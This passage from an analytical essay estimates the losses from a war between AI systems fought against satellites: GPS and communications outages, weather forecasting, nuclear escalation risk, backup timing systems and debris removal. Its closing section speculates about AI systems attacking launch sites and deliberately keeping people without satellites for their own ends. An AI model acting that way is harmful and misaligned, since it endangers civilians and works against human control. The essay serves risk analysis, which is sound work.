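The British study's figure of 3% of calls going unanswered covers only calls from phones that still work, so failing mobile networks could become the bigger problem after several days. In many countries an emergency call can go through any network within reach, which helps if one operator has better clocks than the others.

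Small boats are more exposed than large ships, whose crews have radar and other instruments. O'Connor and colleagues put the loss to American recreational boating at $3.3 billion, twelve times the loss to the power grid, and warn about boaters' safety. Rescuers could still find a distress beacon from the shift in its radio frequency as a satellite passes, but less precisely, so searches would take longer. The receivers that pick up these beacons are on satellites, many of which are navigation satellites. Destroying those satellites would therefore do more harm to people lost at sea than jamming their navigation signals.

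Goward expects more road accidents while drivers get used to navigating without directions. Airliners have several other ways to navigate, and the British study estimates that a week-long outage would cost all of aviation only £4 million.

### What else goes with the satellites

The estimates so far assume that all other satellites still work. London Economics' *The Economic impact of a loss of satellite communications* (2026), a study for ESA, covers the reverse case, a week without any communications satellites but with satellite navigation still working. It estimates the cost to ESA's member states and Canada at €10.2 billion, and possibly as much as €20 billion.

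Shipping would account for €9.6 billion of the cost. Ships far from land depend on satellites for distress calls and contact with ports, and delays to shipping would spread to warehouses and factories. More than 4,000 transatlantic flights would be delayed or cancelled. About 2.2 million people would be completely offline. They are a small part of the population, but many live in remote places with no other connection.

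A war confined to low orbit would probably cost less than London Economics estimated, because its estimate assumed that satellites in every orbit would stop working. Ships with equipment for geostationary satellites could keep using it, although those satellites would have trouble carrying all of Starlink's current traffic.

Satellite links matter most after a disaster, when an earthquake or hurricane has cut cables and brought down phone masts. Rescuers use satellite phones and internet terminals to coordinate, and satellite images to see which roads are open and where buildings have collapsed. The loss of satellites would seem small in a week without disasters, but could be very serious if a large earthquake struck.

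Weather forecasts would get worse within days. Satellites supply most of the observations that forecasting models use, especially over the oceans and in the southern hemisphere, where there are few ground stations. Before satellites, a tropical storm could go undetected until it met a ship or reached land. Geostationary satellites would still show such storms after a war in low orbit. But many of the instruments that measure temperature and humidity at different heights in the atmosphere orbit at about 820 km, where debris lasts for decades. These instruments might survive if an AI system attacked only satellites in Starlink's much lower orbits.

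No one seems to have estimated how many people would die without storm warnings or satellite links in a disaster. The figures for navigation and communications come from rich countries, so they are a poor guide to places with few ground networks and weather stations.

### Why blinded governments might be more likely to start a nuclear war

Forethought argues that losing missile warning would be destabilising, an argument that depends on how little time leaders have. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the US. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust within a minute or so of launch. Ground radars can't detect the warheads until they rise above the horizon, roughly halfway through the flight. A government without satellites would therefore have about 15 minutes to decide how to respond, instead of nearly 30.

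A country that lost its early-warning satellites would lose one way of checking for false alarms. In November 1979, a training program made American computers show a massive Soviet attack, and officers found that it wasn't real by checking the satellites and radars.

A government that fears its missiles will be destroyed on the ground, with too little warning to save them, has a reason to launch them early. Its rival knows this and has a reason to strike before it does. Disabling a country's warning satellites might itself look like the start of an attack, since an attacker would want to remove them first. In 2018 the US said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning systems.

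Observation satellites reduce danger in peacetime by letting each side count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases in 2020, which left satellites as the main way to check. Without them, military planners would tend to assume the worst and might build more weapons or keep them on higher alert.

The effect may not be large. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them can wait out an attack and still retaliate. Warning satellites have themselves raised false alarms. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet satellite to report American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. A war confined to low orbit would also spare many warning satellites.

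Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the risk would rise, but even a small increase could outweigh everything else in this section. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, an extra chance of one in a thousand amounts to

100 million × 0.001 = 100,000 expected deaths

These numbers are only illustrative. In a conflict between AI systems, a government might not know who had disabled its satellites and might blame another nuclear power. This is an inference, but such confusion would make the danger greater than in a war between states that know whom they are fighting.

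### When power, data centres and repair crews are under attack too

Flytkjær and Sabri assume that the outage happens on its own and that backups work as planned. AI systems at war might attack power stations and each other's data centres at the same time, in which case the total loss could be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

The losses would be larger where a system and its backup failed together. Without satellites, a smartphone can work out its location from nearby Wi-Fi and phone masts, but it usually needs a mobile connection and a database in a data centre. If those were down as well, the drivers who keep the British estimate of road losses fairly low would also be unable to navigate. Delivery companies also rely on phone networks to connect drivers to dispatchers. O'Connor and colleagues say their estimate of a $4.1 billion loss for vehicle fleets is probably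 too low, partly because it leaves out the failure of those networks.

Emergency call centres show how two manageable problems can combine into a failure. Suppose that the staff are normally busy 80% of the time. If people make 15% more calls, or if each call takes 15% longer, staff are busy 92% of the time and can still cope. If both happen together, the workload is

0.80 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.06

or 106% of what they can handle. Calls then arrive faster than staff can answer them, and the queue grows until callers give up. A war would bring more injuries and fires, and a loss of satellites would make each call longer.

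Losing satellite time and phones would also slow repairs to the grid, which could matter even more. At Goward's figure of $195 billion, the Texas crisis cost about $28 billion a day. If slower repairs had extended it by a day at that rate, the extra day would have cost nearly as much as O'Connor and colleagues estimate for a whole month without GPS. An extra day would probably cost less than that, since much of the damage, such as burst pipes, happens once. Even so, longer blackouts might be the main economic effect of losing satellites in such a war.

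In other places the losses overlap. A port that has stopped for lack of electricity loses little more when its cranes lose their satellite signal. If the loss of navigation would stop a share *a* of its work and a power cut would stop a share *b*, and the two effects are independent, together they stop

a + b − ab

If a is 30% and b is 60%, the port loses 72% of its work, rather than the 90% you would get by adding them. Adding London Economics' shipping losses to the British losses would count some of the same idle ships twice. O'Connor and colleagues adjusted their figures to limit double counting between industries, but they considered only the loss of navigation and timing.

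The overlap between satellite losses and other war damage mainly affects lost production, because a factory that has already stopped has no more output to lose. But people need ambulances, hospitals and repair crews more as a war destroys more. In a country already badly damaged, losing satellites might therefore add less to the economic loss than in peacetime and far more to the number of deaths.

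## How long would the damage last, and what would shorten it?

Most services would come back long before the orbits recovered. Debris at 800 km can stay up for decades or centuries, but a satellite internet company can launch new satellites to a lower orbit without waiting for the debris to fall, and many of its customers can switch to cable. A service can also fail while its orbit is undamaged. When Galileo failed in 2019, receivers that relied on it alone had no position for six days, although medium orbit was unharmed.

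The table therefore separates damage to the orbit from loss of service. The times without service are rough estimates, assuming that the attacks have stopped and that factories and launch sites still work.

| Damage | How long the orbit stays damaged | How long people go without the service |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | No damage | Usually minutes after the jammer stops |
| Corrupted control system | No damage | Days to weeks |
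| Most GPS satellites destroyed | Indefinitely, though the debris is sparse | Almost no time with a receiver that uses other systems; weeks or months if the receiver needs replacing |
| Radiation in low orbit | Several months to two years | One to three years for satellite internet |
| Debris at 500 km | Months for typical fragments, about three years for heavy pieces | Weeks to months |
| Debris above 800 km | Decades to centuries | Months for internet; years for some weather instruments |
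| Cascade | Centuries | No sudden loss; operators abandon the orbit over years or decades |

The short recovery times for internet service depend on how fast companies now launch satellites. Gopalan and Honnappa cite 4,434 satellite launches in 2025, or about 370 a month. At that pace, replacing 250 destroyed satellites would take about three weeks if the owner had the replacements in stock.

Weather instruments would take longer to replace because each one is complicated and few exist. Operators could fly replacements at 500 km instead of 820 km, but each instrument would cover a narrower strip of the Earth from there, so operators would need more of them.

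After a nuclear explosion in space, a company could start launching satellites again before the radiation had gone. If the dose were still five times the natural level, a satellite built to last ten years would last two, which might be long enough for a cheap satellite to earn back its cost.

Replacing satellites quickly can prolong the damage to the orbit, because fragments can hit the replacements and create more debris. Putting the replacements in a lower orbit avoids most of this problem.

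### How satellite time comes back

If an intruder has corrupted the GPS control system but the satellites are intact, the controllers have to shut the intruder out, measure each satellite's orbit and clock again, and upload new data. The uploads are quick. In January 2016, engineers corrected 15 satellites in about an hour and a half once they knew what was wrong. But uploading through a network that the intruder still controls could make things worse, so the controllers first have to make sure the intruder is gone, which could take much longer.

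A GPS satellite using the original civilian signal takes 12.5 minutes to send its full message, which includes the correction from GPS time to UTC. A receiver can therefore have the right time within 15 minutes of the upload.

The clock it steers may need longer. A sudden jump could upset the equipment that depends on the clock, so many clocks return gradually by running slightly fast or slow. If *s* is the fraction by which the clock changes its rate, then

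time to correct = error / s

A clock that is wrong by 10 microseconds takes nearly three hours to correct if its rate is changed by one part in 10⁹, and 28 hours if its rate is changed by one part in 10¹⁰. Even so, recovery on the ground should take a day or two once the satellites are sending good data.

### How fast could anyone replace navigation satellites?

The US promises to keep at least 24 GPS satellites available 95% of the time and has about 31, which leaves roughly seven spares. The spares already broadcast, so they protect against losses from the start. But if an attacker destroyed several satellites in the same orbital plane, the spares might be in the wrong places, and they don't carry enough fuel to move to another plane.

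More satellites are on order. Evertiq's *Lockheed Martin secures $514 million US Space Force contract* (2026) lists 14 upcoming satellites of the next type, GPS IIIF. The contract pays for two of them, according to Singsit's *USSF awards $514m contract to Lockheed Martin for GPS IIIF* (2026), so each costs about $257 million.

The Space Force has practised launching at short notice. It planned to prepare one GPS satellite in three months, a process that typically takes up to two years (Albon, 2025, *Space Force eyes late May launch of next GPS III satellite*). The satellite launched at the end of May 2025, in the second such test. But this only saves time if a finished satellite is already in storage.

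After a large attack, factory output would limit how quickly satellites could be replaced. The table gives a rough range of recovery times by showing how long it would take, at different past launch rates, to launch the 18 satellites needed to bring a constellation from six back to 24.

| Launches | Satellites per year | Time to launch 18 |
|---|---|---|
| GPS III, December 2018 to May 2025 (8 satellites) | About 1.2 | 15 years |
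| GPS, February 1989 to March 1994 (24 satellites) | About 5 | Nearly 4 years |
| BeiDou in medium orbit, November 2017 to December 2019 (24 satellites) | About 11 | Just over a year and a half |

The GPS III rate is low because the US didn't need a higher one. The other two rates are better guides to what a country can do in a hurry, but both programmes had spent years preparing their production lines. A country that had to expand a factory first would need at least another year.

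Timing would return well before positioning. A timing receiver with a known position needs only one satellite in view, and by the rough calculation given earlier, 12 randomly placed satellites would provide that 99% of the time. If six satellites survived, launching replacements at China's pace would bring the total to 12 in about six months.

### Switching to a system that survived

If GPS failed but Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou kept working, most new phones would hardly be affected. Some industrial receivers could switch to the other systems after a software update, if their chips and antennas can pick up those signals. The rest would need new hardware.

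Suppose that a phone company has 50,000 base stations with GPS-only receivers, and 500 crews who can each replace two a day. The work takes

50,000 / (500 × 2) = 50 working days

or ten weeks, if the company has the receivers. Every other company would be trying to buy them at the same time.

Legal restrictions could also delay recovery. In 2018 the FCC approved the use of Galileo in the US, but not of Russia's GLONASS or China's BeiDou. Regulators could waive the rule in an emergency, though the government might not want the country's phone networks to depend on either system during a war.

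CISA's *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020) adds that the same jamming or solar storm can block all four systems. It distinguishes outages that end within days, for which users should have their own backups, from an outage with no end in sight. Coping with the second kind requires both a new signal and, in most cases, new equipment to receive it.

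### Time from the ground

Anyone who already uses a ground-based source of time can avoid an outage entirely. CISA found that suppliers were offering several systems accurate enough for every critical industry, though the government had not tested the suppliers' figures. It concluded that if infrastructure stopped working without GPS, the cause would be how its owners had designed it. GPS is free, so companies have little reason to pay for a second source unless regulators require one.

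A laboratory can send a very accurate time signal through optical fibre. Radio jammers can't disrupt the signal, but someone can cut the cable. A company that has not arranged a suitable connection before an attack may wait months for one.

**Long-wave radio.** eLoran is the modern version of Loran, which dates from the Second World War. According to Lombardi, it transmits at 100 kHz, and some stations use up to a megawatt of power. At that frequency, a radio wave is 3 km long and follows the curve of the Earth for many hundreds of kilometres. An efficient antenna, a quarter of a wavelength long, measures 750 metres for eLoran and 5 cm for GPS. A pocket-sized jammer can therefore block GPS over a wide area but has almost no effect on eLoran.

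A receiver at a known position can get the time from one eLoran transmitter, whereas finding a position takes at least three. The ground slows the signal, adding a delay that depends on the soil and can reach a few microseconds on a long path over land. Engineers can measure this delay when they install the receiver, which is much easier while satellite time is still available for comparison.

American broadcasters have tested a system that adds precise time stamps to the newest type of digital television signal. The towers and their power supply already exist, and the signals are far stronger than those from satellites. But each tower needs its own accurate clock, and CISA's rule for any backup is that no part of the chain that supplies its time may depend on GPS.

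A caesium clock on site can keep a phone network's time for months without any outside signal. When it drifts too far, technicians can reset it from a portable clock that was set at a laboratory. Hewlett-Packard engineers did something similar in the 1960s, when they flew caesium clocks around the world to compare the time at different laboratories. A good rubidium clock would stay accurate enough during the drive from a laboratory to the nearest base stations. This would be too slow for a whole country but could keep a few important sites running.

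### What was working by late 2026

China has the most extensive ground network. It has 20,000 km of timing fibre with 294 stations, according to *China completes national eLoran network* (2024) from the RNT Foundation (RNTF). Chinese banks and communications companies were already using the country's long-wave time signals in 2023, according to RNTF's *China eLoran used for critical infrastructure. Extension to be complete by 2026* (2023). RNTF is a campaign group with an interest in making China look well ahead, but GPS World's *China completes national eLoran network* quotes the director of China's time service describing the same mix of fibre and long-wave radio. China has built three more stations in its west to extend the radio signal to the whole country. China Daily gives the expected accuracy as about 100 nanoseconds, which would meet even the limit of about 240 nanoseconds that CISA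 thought 5G might need.

The UK has working services on a smaller scale. NPL, the country's measurement laboratory, sends out time by radio, over the internet and through fibre, according to its *National Timing Centre R&D end of programme report 2019-2025*. Finance companies have used the fibre service for eight years, and NPL and Vodafone are developing a version for phone networks. One eLoran transmitter is also sending time, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). The government plans four more sites, with target dates for coverage in 2030 and 2032.

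Most of the British money is for systems that don't exist yet. The UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* announced £71 million in November 2025 to begin the eLoran programme. The main eLoran contract is expected to run from April 2027 to the end of 2030, according to the Find a Tender procurement site. The government's *Cutting-edge timing technology to protect vital services* describes a £180 million programme to broadcast national time from two new sites, and DSIT's *National Timing Centre (NTC) Delivery Programme 2* (2026) records a contract award in July.

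The British eLoran transmitter needs a source of time too. Energy Daily reports on work to connect it to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) by a two-way satellite link. The transmitter would then no longer need navigation satellites, but it would still depend on communications satellites. If a war destroyed those as well, it would have to rely on its own clocks.

The US switched off its Loran stations in 2010 and has no national replacement. It does have NIST's internet time service, the clocks that NIST supplies to some exchanges, and commercial timing services. In October 2026 a Pentagon official said that a plan to protect military bases at home would include "ground-based GPS", according to RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026). He gave no details, so it is unclear whether civilians could use it. Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee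 heard from broadcasters and suppliers of ground-based systems in June.

Continental Europe has national laboratories with excellent clocks, and some phone networks, such as those in Finland, get their time from ground-based sources. Europe's eLoran work is still limited to research and standards. RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) lists three European Space Agency projects, and Inside GNSS expects France to join the British system.

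| | Working in late 2026 | Planned or in development |
|---|---|---|
| China | Long-wave time signals, timing fibre | Nationwide long-wave coverage, due by 2026 |
| UK | One eLoran time signal, national time by radio, internet and fibre | Four more eLoran sites, two timing sites, fibre time for phone networks |
| US | Internet time, clocks at some exchanges, commercial services | "Ground-based GPS" at military bases, television timing |
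| Continental Europe | National laboratories, ground time in some phone networks | eLoran research and standards |

Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia also run Loran systems, according to Inside GNSS. Many other countries would have little backup except their own clocks and any surviving satellites.

### Navigation from low orbit

Satellites in low orbit can also broadcast time. In November 2026 RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026) reported that the Space Force had hired OneWeb to provide navigation and timing. An older service uses Iridium satellites at 780 km. If a satellite there and a GPS satellite transmit with equal power towards the ground, the nearer signal arrives

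(20,200 / 780)² ≈ 670

times stronger, which makes it harder to jam and sometimes strong enough to use indoors. CISA reported in 2020 that such timing was already on sale to American infrastructure companies, although the positions were less accurate than those from GPS.

Low-orbit systems would help most if an attacker jammed GPS or corrupted its control network, and least if a war filled low orbit with debris or radiation. Iridium's satellites fly close to the height where Iridium 33 broke up in 2009. OneWeb's are at about 1,200 km, above the worst of today's debris, but drag there is so weak that any new fragments would stay for centuries.

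Satellites in low orbit often set their own clocks by GPS. If GPS were lost, a backup system that relied on it in this way would drift too. Operators can avoid this with better clocks on board or corrections from the ground.

### Could anyone clean up the debris?

No mission has yet removed a piece of debris from orbit, according to Gopalan and Honnappa. (Space Shuttle astronauts did bring home two stranded communications satellites in 1984, but the Shuttle no longer flies.) In 2024 ADRAS-J, a spacecraft from the Japanese company Astroscale, inspected a spent rocket stage at close range. Three missions are due to go further:

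| Mission | Target | Planned launch |
|---|---|---|
| ADRAS-J2 (Astroscale) | The rocket stage that ADRAS-J inspected | Japan's 2027 fiscal year |
| ELSA-M (Astroscale) | Dead satellites fitted with magnetic docking plates before launch | Astroscale's 2028 fiscal year |
| ClearSpace-1 (European Space Agency) | One dead object | 2028 |

Each costs around $100 million.

Yang (2026), in *Conceptualizing thresholds for effective active debris removal in Low Earth Orbit*, modelled the band between 500 and 600 km and found that debris there would start to decrease if someone removed about 60 large objects a year. At today's prices that would cost $6 billion a year.

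The number follows almost directly from the model's starting assumptions. It begins with 347 pieces of debris and, with no removals, reaches 2,142 after 30 years. Since the model assumes steady growth, the yearly increase is

(2,142 − 347) / 30 ≈ 60

so removing 60 a year just cancels it. The model does not simulate collisions that create new fragments. Yang calls the figure illustrative and expects that a model with fragmentation would require more removals.

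NASA's Jer-Chyi Liou reached a much lower number in 2011. He simulated collisions throughout low orbit and found that removing about five objects a year could keep the amount of debris roughly stable, if operators chose the heaviest objects in the most crowded orbits and disposed of nearly all new satellites properly. Five is probably too low now, because he did the study before the large constellations were launched. But his result shows that the choice of targets matters as much as the number. The best targets are probably the old rocket stages around 850 km, where the risk is most concentrated.

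None of this would do much about the small fragments that a war leaves behind. Low orbit and the regions above it already contain about 1.5 million pieces between 1 and 10 cm. A spacecraft that caught one every day would need

1,500,000 / 365 ≈ 4,100 years

and it could not find most of them, because radar does not track them individually. Each is also on its own path. Turning an orbit by only 10 degrees at 7.5 km/s takes a speed change of 1.3 km/s, so a spacecraft would run out of fuel after a few catches.

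Engineers have proposed using lasers instead. A pulse would vaporise a little of a fragment's surface, and the escaping gas would slow the fragment so that it sank into thicker air. Nobody has built such a system. A laser strong enough to do this could also damage satellites, so other countries might treat it as a weapon.

Removal would be more useful for dead satellites that are still intact, such as those disabled by hacking or radiation, because a satellite removed in time can't break up. But a nuclear explosion could leave thousands of dead satellites, and at $100 million each, removing 1,000 would cost $100 billion. Below about 550 km, it would be cheaper to let drag bring them down.

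### What would a conflict between AI systems change?

All the recovery times given so far are counted from the end of the attacks. In a war between AI systems, the attacks might not end. Nobody has seen such a war, so what follows is conjecture.

Suppose that engineers need R days to repair a control network, and that the attacker breaks in again after it has worked for G days. The service is then available for a fraction

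G / (G + R)

of the time. If repairs take six days, as with Galileo, and the next attack comes after two, people have the service for a quarter of the time. Clocks would do better than that, because two good days are enough to correct them. A rubidium clock that can hold its time for three days would be right for about five days in every eight, and a caesium clock would be right throughout. Continued fighting would therefore harm navigation more than timing.

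Replacing satellites would be harder still. Launch sites are few and easy to find. An AI system might attack any rocket on the pad, even if it didn't aim to hurt civilians, because it couldn't tell whether the rocket carried a navigation satellite or a weapon.

Recovery might also depend on the surviving AI systems' goals. A system that still relied on chip factories and power stations run by people would have a reason to let them restore satellite services, and perhaps to help. A system that no longer needed people might be indifferent to their recovery and use the remaining rockets and factories for its own purposes. It might also deliberately keep people without satellites if it expected them to use the satellites against it. There is no evidence about which is more likely.

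Advanced automation could speed up repairs if people or a cooperative AI system controlled it. The quickest gains would probably come from software, such as updates that let existing receivers use whatever signals remained. In 2021, researchers found their position to within about 8 metres from Starlink's internet signals, which SpaceX did not design for navigation. But after a war fought partly by hacking, companies would be wary of installing software that an AI system had written in a hurry.

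Building satellites would speed up less. Suppose that design and software take 40% of the time, and that automation makes that part ten times faster. The whole job then takes

0.60 + 0.40 / 10 = 64%

of the original time, so a two-year project still takes 15 months. To go much faster, robots would have to take over the manufacturing and testing too.

Large fleets of robotic spacecraft might eventually make it affordable to collect thousands of dead satellites. But a spacecraft that can grab a dead satellite can also grab a working one. If two rival AI systems both survived, each might distrust the other's cleanup craft and shoot them down, adding more debris than the craft would have removed.
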